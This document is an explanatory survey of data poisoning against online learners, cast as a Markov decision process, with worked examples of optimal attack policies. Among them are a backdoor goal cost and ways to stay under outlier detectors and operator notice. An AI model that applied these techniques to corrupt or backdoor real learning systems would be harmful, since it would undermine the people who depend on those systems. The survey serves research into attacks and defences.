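# Data poisoning of online learners as a sequential decision problem

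## Online learning, data poisoning and Markov decision processes

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or addition of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Most research on it concerns models that train once, on a dataset collected beforehand. Many working systems, however, keep learning while in use. A spam filter, intrusion detector or recommender may train on whatever its users send, and an online learner, the extreme case, updates its model after each new data point or small batch. An attacker with access to such a stream can interfere many times and observe the effect of each change before choosing the next. The attacker therefore faces a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, and control theory and the theory of Markov decision processes provide the mathematics for such problems.

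### Learning one point at a time

Let θₜ stand for the learner's model after t updates (a list of numbers, such as the weights of a classifier) and zₜ for the point that arrives next. The update rule is the function f that turns these two into the next model:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ)

In online gradient descent, the standard example, f takes one step downhill on the error that the current model makes on the new point:

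θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that is large when the model fits the point badly. Its gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η scales the step. Suppose the model is a single number θ that tracks the average of a stream, with loss ½(θ − z)² on each point z. The gradient is θ − z, so each update moves θ a fraction η of the way to the new point, which the learner can then discard. With η = 0.1, a new point at 5 moves a model at 2 to 2.3.

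An offline learner has all its data at once and looks for the model that minimises the total loss, usually with a penalty on large weights. This model does not depend on the order of the data, and it satisfies a convenient mathematical condition, which is that the gradient of the total loss is zero. An online learner's model is the result of a sequence of updates and generally satisfies no such condition.

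The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) distinguishes online gradient descent from stochastic gradient descent, although the two algorithms look the same when written down. In the online theory an adversary may choose every loss, whereas in the stochastic version the losses come from a fixed distribution. Poisoning research usually assumes a setting between these two, in which clean points are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and an attacker tampers with some or all of them.

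*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that, for convex losses, an online learner's regret over T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T, even if an adversary chooses the losses. Regret is the learner's cumulative loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. Both losses are measured on the data the learner received, including the poisoned points, so a learner that follows a poisoned stream can have low regret and still end up with a useless model.

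### Poisoning a fixed dataset

Poisoning attacks happen during training and change the model, including how it handles inputs that the attacker may never touch. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves the name "evasion" for later attacks, which leave the finished model unchanged but modify its input to cause an error. The two stages overlap in systems that keep learning in service. NIST gives the example of detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the monitored signals drift, and an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to miss a real attack.

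The offline version of the attacker's problem has a standard form. Let D be the clean data, A the set of poisoned points that the attacker adds, and L the total loss of a model on a dataset. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write it for a classifier that outputs the probability of one of two classes:

choose A to maximise L(D, θ̂), where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ A, θ) + ρ‖θ‖²

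This is a bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. In the inner problem, the learner trains on clean and poisoned points together, with a penalty of weight ρ on large parameters. In the outer problem, the attacker maximises the damage, measured only on clean data. The attacker must solve the inner problem again for each candidate A.

The usual approach is to replace the inner problem with a condition that its solution must satisfy. For logistic regression, the penalty guarantees a single minimum, so the attacker can replace "θ̂ minimises the loss" with the equation "the gradient at θ̂ is zero" and treat it as a constraint. Biggio and colleagues used optimality conditions of this kind in 2012 to poison support vector machines, a family of classifiers, by following the gradient of the error with respect to the poisoned point. Mei and Zhu generalised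 the method in 2015. Their attacker looks for the smallest change to the training set that makes the learner arrive at a chosen target model.

Finding a damaging attack this way is much easier than proving that no worse one exists. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) credits Mei and Zhu with a proof that the bilevel approach gives optimal attacks on simple models. The proof assumes that the problem is solved exactly. Costa and colleagues point out that Mei and Zhu's attack on logistic regression, computed by gradient descent on one dataset of spam emails, was not certified as globally optimal. In their own tests on eight datasets, attacks found by local search lowered the classifier's performance on most of them. A better formulation gave considerably tighter provable bounds, but certifying the best attack remained difficult. They also report that a 2025 attempt on ridge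 regression, an even simpler learner, proved optimality only on toy examples. For neural networks, where the inner problem has no unique or exactly computable solution, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* treats most known attacks as heuristics for the bilevel problem.

### Why order and feedback change the problem

If the earlier model that tracks an average is at 2 with η = 0.1, and the attacker replaces the incoming 5 with a 12, the next model is 3.0 instead of 2.3. Each later clean point shrinks this error of 0.7 by a tenth, so about 0.24 remains after ten more updates. With a constant learning rate, the same alteration therefore affects the final model more if it comes late. If the learning rate instead falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the model is the plain average of all the points so far, and the timing of the alteration doesn't affect the final model. An early alteration still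 affects more of the models in between. The best time to attack therefore depends on the learning rate and on whether the attacker cares about the last model or all of them.

In this example the error fades at the same rate whatever other points arrive, but for most learners the rate depends on those points. The step that a logistic classifier takes on a clean point depends on the model's current parameters, so an altered point changes how the learner responds to the unaltered points after it. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, have to trace this influence with the chain rule, using one factor for every update between the altered point and the model of interest, because the optimality conditions that simplified the offline problem no longer apply.

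Feedback also matters because the attacker does not know what data will arrive. An attacker who knew every future point could in principle plan the whole attack in advance. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that keeps a running centre of recent traffic and flags anything further than a radius r from it. The attacker can send new data but cannot edit old data, and wants to move the centre until some malicious input falls inside the radius. Each poisoned point must also land inside the radius, or the detector rejects it, and the most effective place is the edge nearest the malicious input. That edge moves with the centre, which innocent traffic keeps shifting. A point prepared an hour ago may now fall outside the radius and be rejected, or fall too far inside it and move the centre less than it could.

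Such an attacker needs a rule that gives the next poisoned point for any position of the centre. Kloft and Laskov define an attack strategy this way, as a function of the learner's current state. In their model, the attacker can observe that state because anyone who listens to the same traffic can train approximately the same detector. This is a strong assumption, but a common one in security research, where analysts prefer not to rely on the defender's secrets.

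### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a partly random world. At each step, the world is in some state s. The agent chooses an action a and incurs a cost g(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A policy φ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Much of the reinforcement learning literature uses rewards to maximise instead of costs to minimise, where a reward is a cost with the opposite sign.

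A decision process is Markov if, given the present state and action, the past gives no further information about what comes next. For a learner that applies plain gradient steps, the current model summarises the past. If the learner also stores its last hundred points, replacing the oldest as each new one arrives, the state must include those points too.

To compare policies one has to add up costs over time. The commonest way is to discount them, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under policy φ is the expected discounted total from that state onwards:

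V(s) = E[ g(s₀, a₀) + γ g(s₁, a₁) + γ² g(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and aₜ = φ(sₜ)

Everything after the first term is γ times the same kind of sum, begun one step later. Hence the Bellman equation:

V(s) = g(s, φ(s)) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

The lowest value that any policy can reach, V⋆, satisfies a version with a choice in it:

V⋆(s) = the minimum over a of { g(s, a) + γ E[ V⋆(s′) ] }

A policy that chooses an action attaining the minimum in each state is optimal. The equation replaces a search over infinite sequences of actions with one comparison of actions per state. When there are few states, it is easy to solve by starting with any values, computing the right-hand side, substituting the results back in, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

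In a toy example of such an attack, the learner's model is sound, bent or captured. At each step, the attacker incurs a penalty of 4 unless the model is captured, and a further penalty of 1 if it alters the incoming point. An altered point moves the model one state towards captured, or keeps it there if it is already captured. A clean point moves the model one state back towards sound, or keeps it there if it is already sound. The solution below uses γ = 0.9.

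| State | Alter the point | Leave it clean | V⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 + 0.9 × 14 = 17.6 | 4 + 0.9 × 17.6 = 19.84 | 17.6 |
| Bent | 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 | 4 + 0.9 × 17.6 = 19.84 | 14 |
| Captured | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 | 10 |

Altering the data is the optimal action in every state, but an attacker who looks only one update ahead would never start. From the sound state, an alteration costs 1 and brings no benefit at the next step, because a bent model is as useless to the attacker as a sound one. This attacker therefore incurs a cost of 4 at every step, for a discounted total of 40, compared with 17.6 for an attacker who always alters the data. If γ is below one half, leaving a sound model alone minimizes the total discounted cost.

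Discounting suits an attacker who values early success, or who may lose access to the stream. For a learner that runs indefinitely, the long-run average cost per step can be the better measure. It is the limit, as T grows, of the expected total over T steps divided by T. In the toy it is 1 for an attacker who always alters and 4 for one who never does, whatever the initial state. The two expensive steps on the way to capture vanish from the average, as would two thousand. If the best average J is the same from every starting state, the corresponding Bellman equation is

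J + h(s) = the minimum over a of { g(s, a) + E[ h(s′) ] }

where h(s) records how much more it costs in total to start from s than from some reference state. Taking the captured state as the reference, h is 4 for the bent state and 8 for the sound one, so the averaging criterion still keeps track of the price of getting started, even though J does not show it.

Real attacks are still hard to calculate. Even a model with twenty parameters, each rounded to one of ten values, has 10²⁰ states, and the table above would need a row for each one.

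### How the idea developed

This line of work begins with the moving detector, which Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, traces to his 2005 master's thesis on a detector that never forgets a point. He and Anthony Joseph published an analysis in 2006, the year to which NIST dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Kloft and Laskov replaced the endless memory with a finite window, which made the attacker's work far easier. A second strand came from machine teaching, the study of how to choose training examples that bring a learner to a given model; in Mei and Zhu's 2015 framework, the teacher is an attacker. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, then proposed treating the learner as a control system, with the model as its state, the training points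 as the control inputs, and penalties for failing to do harm and for the effort of altering data. Offline poisoning becomes the degenerate case with a single step, which Zhu notes is equivalent to the bilevel optimisation. He also acknowledged that a unified view does not by itself produce efficient solutions, because the learner's dynamics are usually nonlinear and the attacker may not know them fully. His main formulation was deterministic and gave the attacker a clean reference sequence in advance. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) instead considered an attacker who sees each clean point only as it arrives and does not know the distribution behind it, and they wrote the problem as a Markov decision process.

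## How the attacker's problem is written as a decision process

Zhang and colleagues place their attacker between a data source and a learner. The attacker sees each clean point and may change it before the learner receives it. Writing this as a Markov decision process requires choosing the state, actions, transitions, costs and objective. Other researchers have chosen differently, and several of these differences change the best attack.

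In this example, the learner is again the running average from the previous section. Its model is at 2, its learning rate is 0.1, and a clean data point of 5 is about to arrive. The attacker wants the model at 10.

### State, action, transition and cost

The state is the pair s = (θ, z), where θ is the learner's current model and z is the clean point that has just arrived. In the example, s = (2, 5). The action is a point a that replaces z. The attacker can choose any point in the data space, including z itself, which leaves the stream unchanged. The attacker cannot change earlier points. Zhang and colleagues point out that Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker does not face this restriction.

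The next state is (θ′, z′), where

θ′ = f(θ, a), and z′ is a fresh draw from P

and P is the distribution of clean data. The learner never receives z. If the attacker replaces the 5 with a 12, the next state is 3.0 together with whatever clean point comes next. With a deterministic update rule, all the randomness is in z′. The attacker fully determines θ′ and has no influence on z′.

This assumption of no influence can fail. For example, a recommender's suggestions affect what its users click on, so the next clean point depends on the current model. If P depends on θ, the problem is still a Markov decision process, but the attacker can influence the clean data as well as the poisoned data.

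The running cost has two parts:

g(s, a) = perturbation cost(z, a) + λ × goal cost(θ)

The perturbation cost measures how much the attacker changes the data, for example by the squared distance ‖a − z‖². The goal cost measures how far the learner is from what the attacker wants. Suppose both are squared distances and the goal cost is weighted by λ = 10. Replacing the 5 with a 12 gives a perturbation cost of 49 and a weighted goal cost of 10 × (2 − 10)² = 640, for a total of 689. Leaving the 5 alone gives a total of 640. At the next step, the weighted goal cost is 490 with the alteration and 592.9 without it. The alteration therefore adds 49 to the cost now and lowers the cost one step later by 102.9, before discounting, with smaller reductions after that.

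The weight λ has no natural value, because it converts distances between models into distances between data points. Zhang and colleagues set it to 10 in one experiment and 100 in another. The perturbation cost is also a rough measure of the risk of detection. Zhu describes an adversary's costs as reflecting a wish to do harm and to be hard to detect, but a defender who receives only the altered point a cannot measure its distance from the original point z. If an attacker changes a 5 to a 12, for example, the defender can use a filter to check whether 12 is plausible, but not to find out how far the value was moved.

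Finally, the attacker discounts later steps. The best policy has the lowest expected discounted total, starting from a fixed, known initial model θ₀ and a random first clean point. The experiments use γ = 0.99, so the discount weights add up to 100 and the attacker is in effect planning for about a hundred updates.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the update rule, the current model and all the data so far, and may also have a sample collected before the attack began. The attacker still can't calculate the optimal policy exactly, because the expectation involves the unknown distribution P. The attacker therefore has to estimate P from the stream and revise the policy as the estimate improves.

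### What the attacker can want

The goal cost is where the attacker's purpose enters, and the rest of the model stays the same when it changes. To hold the learner at a target model θ†, Zhang and colleagues use

goal cost(θ) = ‖θ − θ†‖²

An attacker who only wants to ruin a good model θ̂, perhaps one estimated from clean data, needs no target and can reward distance instead:

goal cost(θ) = −‖θ − θ̂‖²

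To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a special input, pairs it with the answer that the learner should give, and uses the learner's own loss on this example z†:

goal cost(θ) = ℓ(θ, z†)

This is small when the learner gives the attacker's answer.

The second formula can lack a minimum. In the running average, changing the data by δ moves the next model by ηδ. The penalty for the change grows as δ² and the reward as λη²δ². If λη² is greater than 1, then beyond some size a larger change is always better, even over a single update, so no best attack exists. Limits on the data or on the possible models prevent this, and Zhang and colleagues assume both in their theoretical analysis.

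The backdoor formula covers only one input, so a model that gives the attacker's answer there and nonsense everywhere else gets a perfect score. An attacker who wants the backdoor to go unnoticed would have to add a second term, such as the loss on ordinary clean data.

Zhu's formulation includes stricter versions of these goals, with an infinite penalty for missing them. The attacker can require that the final model equal θ† exactly, or that a linear classifier assign a particular future input x† to the positive class by a margin m, which means θ · x† ≥ m. Such penalties make sense for the final model, but if they applied to every model along the way, the total would be infinite for every policy unless the learner already met the condition at the start.

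### Other choices of state, action and objective

In Zhu's formulation for an online learner, the state is the model alone, and the penalty for failing to do harm depends only on the final model. The penalty for effort can be either the distance between the attacker's points and the clean reference sequence, or a constant 1 for every point, which favours short attacks. Because the attacker has the reference sequence in advance, the clean point at step t is part of the problem's description and need not be in the state.

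*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) also uses θ alone, but for a different reason. At every step, the attacker knows the current model and proposes a poisoned point a. The learner receives a with probability ε; otherwise it receives a clean draw from P. In the running average with ε = 0.1, an attacker who proposes 12 when the model is at 2 moves it to 3.0 one time in ten. The other nine times, the model moves a tenth of the way to a clean point. The attacker can choose any a in an allowed set 𝒜 without penalty, so the clean point doesn't affect the choice. The set can represent the learner's rules for its inputs or the attacker's wish to avoid an outlier detector.

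Bose and colleagues define the attacker's objective as the long-run average of an adversarial loss, such as the learner's error on data the attacker cares about. They assume the process is ergodic, meaning here that it settles into the same long-run distribution of models from any starting point, so the average equals the expected loss under that distribution. The long-run average is a convenient basis for certificates, but it gives no weight to damage that the learner later repairs.

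Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study an attacker who cannot touch the inputs and changes only the labels. Each input has a clean label y and a target label y†, the answer that the attacker would like the learner to give. The action is a single number a, and the learner receives the label

(1 − a) y + a y†

With a clean label of 1, a target of −1 and a = 0.25, the learner trains on 0.5. It trains on the clean labels at a = 0 and the target labels at a = 1. Values outside this range let the attacker push the label past either one. In the main version, the same a applies to every label in a small batch, so the action is a single number however large the inputs are. The method requires a learner that accepts fractional labels.

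The goal cost in this model is half the average squared difference between the learner's predictions and the target labels. For neural networks this is a better measure than distance between parameters, because reordering a network's hidden units changes θ but not the function it computes. The perturbation cost is proportional to a², with a coefficient C that corresponds to 1/λ.

Margiotta and colleagues discount with γ = 0.995 and assume that the costs after the learner settles dominate the total. Their linear learner, with ten inputs and a learning rate of 0.2, takes about 50 updates to forget its old weights. Those first 50 updates account for about 22 per cent of the total discount weight, so the assumption is reasonable for that learner but not exact. It would be a poor assumption for an attacker who expects to lose access within an hour.

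Kloft and Laskov's attacker adds new points rather than altering existing ones, so the model can't use a penalty based on the size of the change. The detector's radius r limits the attacker instead, and success is measured by how far the centre has moved towards the malicious input, in units of r. In one version of the model, each arriving point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Bose and colleagues use nearly the same arrival rule.

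| Formulation | State | Action | Price or limit | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | θ and the clean point z | Replace z with a | Size of the change | Discounted sum of goal and perturbation costs |
| Zhu, online learner | θ | Supply the training point a | Distance from a clean sequence, or 1 per point | Total effort plus a cost on the final model |
| Bose and colleagues | θ | Propose a, which the learner receives with probability ε | a must belong to 𝒜 | Long-run average of the adversarial loss |
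| Margiotta and colleagues | θ and the current batch | Choose one number that mixes clean and target labels | Proportional to a² | Discounted sum of goal and perturbation costs |
| Kloft and Laskov | The centre, with stored points or a count where needed | Add a | a must lie within r of the centre; in one version, a fixed share of arrivals | Movement of the centre towards the malicious input |

These differences affect how large the optimal perturbations are. If the objective penalizes larger changes, the attacker makes small changes when small ones suffice. If the only limit is an allowed set, the attacker has no reason to make smaller changes than the set permits, and the best point often lies on its edge, as it does for Kloft and Laskov's detector. We can therefore infer little about the second kind of model from a result about the size of optimal perturbations in the first.

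### When the model alone is not a sufficient state

A proposed state is sufficient if it makes the process Markov, meaning that the current state and the attacker's action determine the distribution of the next state and the cost. One can show that a state is insufficient by finding two situations that it describes identically but in which the same action has different consequences.

The sliding window from the previous section is an example. Suppose a learner averages its last three points and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. Its model is 2 whether it received 0, 2 and 4 in that order or 4, 2 and 0. If the attacker then adds a 5, the learner drops the 0 in the first case and its model rises to 3.67. In the second case it drops the 4 and its model rises only to 2.33. The attacker therefore needs to know the stored points and their order.

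Kloft and Laskov compare several rules for what to drop. If the learner discards a random point, or the one nearest to the new arrival, the attacker needs the stored points but not their order. Under a rule they call average-out, the learner subtracts a copy of the current centre in place of any stored point, which gives

θ′ = θ + (a − θ)/n

for a window of nominal size n. This is the running average with η = 1/n, and the centre alone is sufficient.

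If the learner keeps every point, n grows and each new point moves the average less. A 12 raises an average of 2 by 1 if it arrives as the tenth point, but by only 0.01 if it arrives as the thousandth. The state must therefore include the number of points so far, as it must for any learning rate that falls on a schedule. The count also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Kloft and Laskov find that keeping every point makes the attack much harder, while Wang and Chaudhuri report that learners with rapidly decaying learning rates are more susceptible to attack. Kloft and Laskov's attacker begins after the detector has accumulated n clean points. An attacker with access to the stream from the start can poison the early points, when the steps are large, and later clean data corrects the damage only slowly.

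Many deep-learning systems use update rules with a memory of their own. With momentum, the learner keeps a running sum v of past gradients and moves along that sum:

v′ = βv + ∇ℓ(θ, a), θ′ = θ − ηv′

where β, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Take the model at 2, the point 5 and η = 0.1 once more, so that the gradient is −3. If v is 0, the next model is 2.3. If v is −10 because recent points pulled the model upwards, the next model is 3.2, and if v is +10, it is 1.4. The state must be (θ, v). Adam, a common alternative, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of gradients and one of squared gradients, and uses the step count to correct them early in training. An attacker who wants a sufficient state must therefore track about three times as many numbers as the model has parameters.

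A replay buffer stores past examples, and the learner repeatedly draws training data from it. Its contents belong in the state for the same reason as the sliding window, and they can be much larger than the model. A poisoned point in the buffer may affect the learner many times or never, depending on which examples the learner draws.

The attacker's own situation can matter as much as the learner's memory. In federated learning, a central server combines model updates from many devices and usually selects only some of them for each round. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) considers an attacker who controls several devices. The state contains the global model and which of those devices the server has selected for the round. Even with the same global model, the attacker has more options when five of its devices are selected than when none are.

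A budget has a similar effect. *Learning to Attack* (2026) studies attacks on contextual bandits, learners that repeatedly choose among several options after seeing a description of each. The attacker may alter every description slightly, but the total size of the alterations over the whole attack cannot exceed B. The remaining budget limits every later action, so a sufficient state must include it. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies learners that receive a sequence of tasks, and limits both the number of tasks the attacker can poison and the size of each attack. Only the first limit requires a running count, because a fixed cap on the size of each attack just restricts the available actions.

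The toy attack in the previous section shows how a budget changes the best action. The model could be sound, bent or captured. The attacker incurred a cost of 4 for each step the model was not captured and 1 for each alteration, and with unlimited alterations it always altered. Now suppose the model is sound and the attacker has one alteration left. Using it bends the model, but the next clean point straightens it, so the total cost is 41, compared with 40 for doing nothing. With two alterations left, the attacker can capture the model for one step, and the total is 38.66. The attacker should therefore alter the next point with two alterations left but not with one, even though the model is sound in both cases.

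Bose and colleagues avoid this extra variable by fixing the probability of poisoning at each step. With ε = 0.1, the learner receives about 100 poisoned points over 1,000 steps, but the attacker's chance at the next step is the same however many points have already been poisoned. The drawback is that the attacker cannot save up poisoned points for the moment when they would do most damage. Zhang and colleagues also keep the budget out of the state, by penalizing the attacker for each change. However, Zhu notes, in discussing attacks on finished models, that the control formulation assumes penalties that add up over steps. The risk of detection may not add up this way, since ten strange messages in a minute are more likely to alert an operator than ten in a year. A model of that risk would need a record of recent alterations in the state.

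### When the attacker cannot see the model

So far the attacker has known θ at every step. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) compares a "monitoring" attacker to the white-box attacker in supervised learning, who knows the learner's parameters, and a "tapping" attacker to the black-box attacker, who doesn't. The attacker in *Learning to Attack* is of the second kind. It sees the true descriptions and the option the learner chooses, but not the learner's parameters or rewards.

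An attacker who cannot inspect θ can still calculate it by running a copy of the learner, provided the attacker knows the initial model, the deterministic update rule and every point the learner receives. If the attacker also lacks other information, such as the initial model, some of the clean data or the learner's random choices, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. The state evolves as before, but the attacker receives only an observation o, whose probability depends on that state.

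The attacker can respond by keeping a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here T is the probability of moving from s to s′, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The belief summarises everything in the history of actions and observations that is relevant to the future, so it can serve as the state. The attacker again faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with beliefs instead of models as its states.

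Suppose, in the toy attack, that an altered point reaches the learner only half the time and that the filter starts out sound. After one attempt, the attacker believes the filter is equally likely to be sound or bent. The attacker then sends a test message, which gets past a sound filter with probability 0.2 and a bent one with probability 0.6. If the message gets through, the probability that the filter is bent rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. If it is blocked, the probability falls to 1/3. A good policy may send test messages even when they do not harm the learner, because the attacker learns about the filter from them. They have no such value in the fully observed problem, where the attacker already knows the filter's state.

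A belief over three possible models takes only two numbers, but for a network with a million parameters it is a probability distribution over a million-dimensional space, which no attacker can store exactly. In practice, the attacker can instead use a record of recent observations, a single best estimate of θ, or a view of part of the model. Margiotta and colleagues use a partial view for one attacker, which they train by reinforcement learning against a two-layer network. It sees only the final layer's weights, because including all the weights made the learning problem too large. These weights are not strictly a sufficient state, since the hidden weights also affect what the learner does next. The omission probably matters little in their case, because the clean and target networks have identical hidden weights and differ only in the sign of the final layer.

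Bose and colleagues let the attacker see everything, including the learner's full history. They concede that this may look unrealistic, but they want to bound the worst case, and they point out that an attacker with enough side knowledge can infer hidden parameters from a model's predictions. A bound on a fully informed attacker also covers less informed ones, because the fully informed attacker can do anything they can by ignoring the extra information. However, an attack that needs to read θ at every step shows what is possible with that access, and it may overstate the danger to a system that keeps its parameters private.

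### Which model the goal cost depends on

In the running cost of Zhang and colleagues, the goal cost depends on the current model θₜ, which the attacker's present action can no longer change. The action affects θₜ₊₁ at the earliest. For an attacker who plans over an unlimited future, this hardly matters, because one can regroup the same total:

Σ γᵗ [ perturbation costₜ + λ goal cost(θₜ) ] = λ goal cost(θ₀) + Σ γᵗ [ perturbation costₜ + γλ goal cost(θₜ₊₁) ]

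Both sums start at t = 0. The attacker cannot control θ₀, so the first term on the right is a constant. Scoring the current model with weight λ therefore gives the same optimal policy as scoring the next model with weight γλ, and with γ = 0.99 the two weights are almost equal.

This difference determines how a greedy attacker behaves. Zhang and colleagues define a greedy attacker as one who picks the action with the lowest running cost at the current step. If the goal cost depends on θₜ, the action affects only the perturbation cost, which is lowest when a = z, so the greedy attacker never changes anything. In the running-average example, sending a 12 has a cost of 689 and leaving the 5 has a cost of 640, so this attacker leaves the 5.

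If the goal cost depends on the next model instead, the attacker minimises

(a − z)² + λ(θ′ − θ†)², with θ′ = θ + η(a − θ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = z + λη(θ† − θ₀′)/(1 + λη²)

where θ₀′ is the next model if the attacker does nothing, 2.3 in the example. With η = 0.1, λ = 10 and a target of 10, the change is 7.7/1.1 = 7, so the best greedy action is to replace the 5 with exactly 12. The total is 539, against 592.9 for no change.

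The experimental formulas of Zhang and colleagues differ in which model the goal cost evaluates. For the clustering learner, the cost contains f(θ, a), the model after the update, so a greedy attacker has a reason to act. For logistic regression, the printed formula contains θₜ, the model before the update. Taken literally, this formula makes the greedy attack identical to no attack, so any comparison with a planning attacker would depend on which version the code used.

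Margiotta and colleagues state the requirement openly: because an action has no immediate effect on the learner, the greedy objective has to include the next training step. Their greedy attacker minimises the expected value of

perturbation costₜ + w × goal cost(θₜ₊₁)

where w is an adjustable weight. It can be much larger than 1. For their linear learner they use the number of inputs divided by the learning rate, which is 50 with the settings given earlier. That is also roughly the number of updates for which a change to the weights persists, so w makes the next model stand in for all the later ones that the same action will influence. A greedy attacker with a well-chosen w therefore takes some account of the future without planning for it.

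Planning over a fixed number of steps does not completely remove the timing problem. If an attacker plans h steps ahead and scores the current model at each step, the last action affects no scored model, so the optimal last action is always to leave the data clean. With h = 1, this is the idle greedy attacker again. Learners with memory can lengthen the delay. Under momentum with β = 0.9, the first update contains only about a tenth of the total effect that an altered gradient will eventually have. If a learner puts new points into a replay buffer and trains on them later, a poisoned point may not affect the next update at all, and a greedy attacker would again do nothing unless the goal cost depended on a model late enough for the point to have affected it.

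## Linear learners, where the best attack can be calculated

When models and data points are continuous, the attacker cannot tabulate every state, and the Bellman equation usually has no exact solution. Control theory gives an exact solution when the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the costs are quadratic. The value function is then quadratic too, so the attacker only has to find a few coefficients. The running average is a learner of this kind, so we can compare the greedy attacker exactly with the best possible one.

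### Solving the running average

Let u be the change that the attacker makes to a clean point z, so that the learner receives z + u:

θ′ = (1 − η)θ + η(z + u)

The attacker's running cost is λ(θ − θ†)² + u². The clean points are independent draws with mean μ, and D = θ† − μ is the gap between the attacker's target and this mean. Without an attack, the learner settles near μ and the first term of the cost is about λD² at every step.

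Write V(θ) for the lowest expected discounted cost from model θ onwards, averaged over the clean point about to arrive. The Bellman equation is

V(θ) = λ(θ − θ†)² + E[ the minimum over u of { u² + γV(θ′) } ]

The minimum is inside the expectation because the attacker sees z before choosing u. Now suppose that V has the form

V(θ) = p(θ − θ†)² + 2r(θ − θ†) + c

with p, r and c still unknown. Let m = (1 − η)θ + ηz be the next model if the attacker does nothing, so that θ′ = m + ηu. Setting the derivative of u² + γV(m + ηu) to zero gives the best push:

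u = −γη [ p(m − θ†) + r ] / (1 + γη²p)

With this u, the squared term of the minimum is γp(m − θ†)²/(1 + γη²p). Since m contains θ only through (1 − η)θ, the coefficient of θ² picks up a factor of (1 − η)². The two sides of the Bellman equation must agree for every θ, so

p = λ + γp(1 − η)²/(1 + γη²p)

Matching the linear terms in the same way gives

r = −γη(1 − η)pD / (1 + γη²p − γ(1 − η))

The constant c does not affect the attacker's choice, so the assumed form satisfies the equation. The infinite sequence of decisions then reduces to solving one quadratic equation for p.

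The numbers in this example are a fresh calculation from these formulas, not results from a published experiment. Take η = 0.1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. The equation for p becomes

0.0099p² + 0.1882p − 1 = 0

and its positive solution is p = 4.33. If the attacker could only watch, the corresponding coefficient would be λ/(1 − γ(1 − η)²), or 5.05. The other coefficient is r = −2.54D.

### How the best attack spreads its effort

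With these coefficients, the best push is

u = 0.411(θ† − m) + 0.241D

The first term is a correction that shrinks as the model approaches the target. The second is constant, because the clean data pull the model back towards μ at every step.

Suppose the learner starts at the true mean and every clean point equals that mean. The first push is then 0.65D. Later pushes decline towards 0.48D, and the learner ends 48 per cent of the way to the target. If the true mean is 2 and the target is 10, the attacker changes the first point from 2 to 7.2, and later points to values that fall towards 5.8. The model also settles at 5.8, because a running average converges to the value it keeps receiving. About half of the adjustment happens in the first five updates.

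The attacker pushes harder at the beginning because an early push moves all later models closer to the target, and because the early models are the furthest from it. The attacker stops well short of the target because the extra push needed to get closer would outweigh the benefit. Holding the learner at θ† would take a push of D at every step, and the penalty per step would be the same as for leaving the learner alone.

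One can find the resting point without solving for p. A push of u moves the next model by ηu, the one after it by (1 − η)ηu, and so on. At the resting point, the price of a slightly larger push must equal the discounted benefit to all these later models. This condition gives

share of the gap closed = κ/(1 + κ), where κ = λγη/(1 − γ(1 − η))

As γ approaches 1, κ approaches λ and the learning rate stops mattering. Each push moves a slower learner less, but its effect lasts longer, and over an unlimited future these two differences cancel. With λ = 1, the undiscounted attacker therefore closes half of the gap whatever the learning rate. With the same λ and γ = 0.99, the attacker closes 48 per cent of the gap when η is 0.1 but only 33 per cent when η is 0.01, because at the lower rate the benefit of each push is spread over hundreds of updates and the attacker gives the later ones little weight.

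If the clean points vary randomly with variance σ², the expected total rises by 4.1σ² whatever the current model, but the formula for u stays the same. The attacker can therefore plan as if every future point were equal to its mean, a property control theorists call certainty equivalence. *Model-free optimal control of discrete-time systems with additive and multiplicative noises* (2020) derives the same kind of constant for linear systems in general, and the constant stays finite only because of the discount factor. Not knowing the distribution P is much less of a problem for the attacker as a result, because the best policy depends on P only through its mean, which is easy to estimate from a stream.

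Seeing the incoming point helps the attacker very little here. If the attacker had to choose u before seeing z, the variation would add 4.3σ² to the attacker's objective instead of 4.1σ².

### The greedy attacker on the same learner

For a greedy attacker who scores the next model with weight w, the best push has the form found in the previous section:

u = wη(θ† − m)/(1 + wη²)

and the learner comes to rest wη/(1 + wη) of the way to the target.

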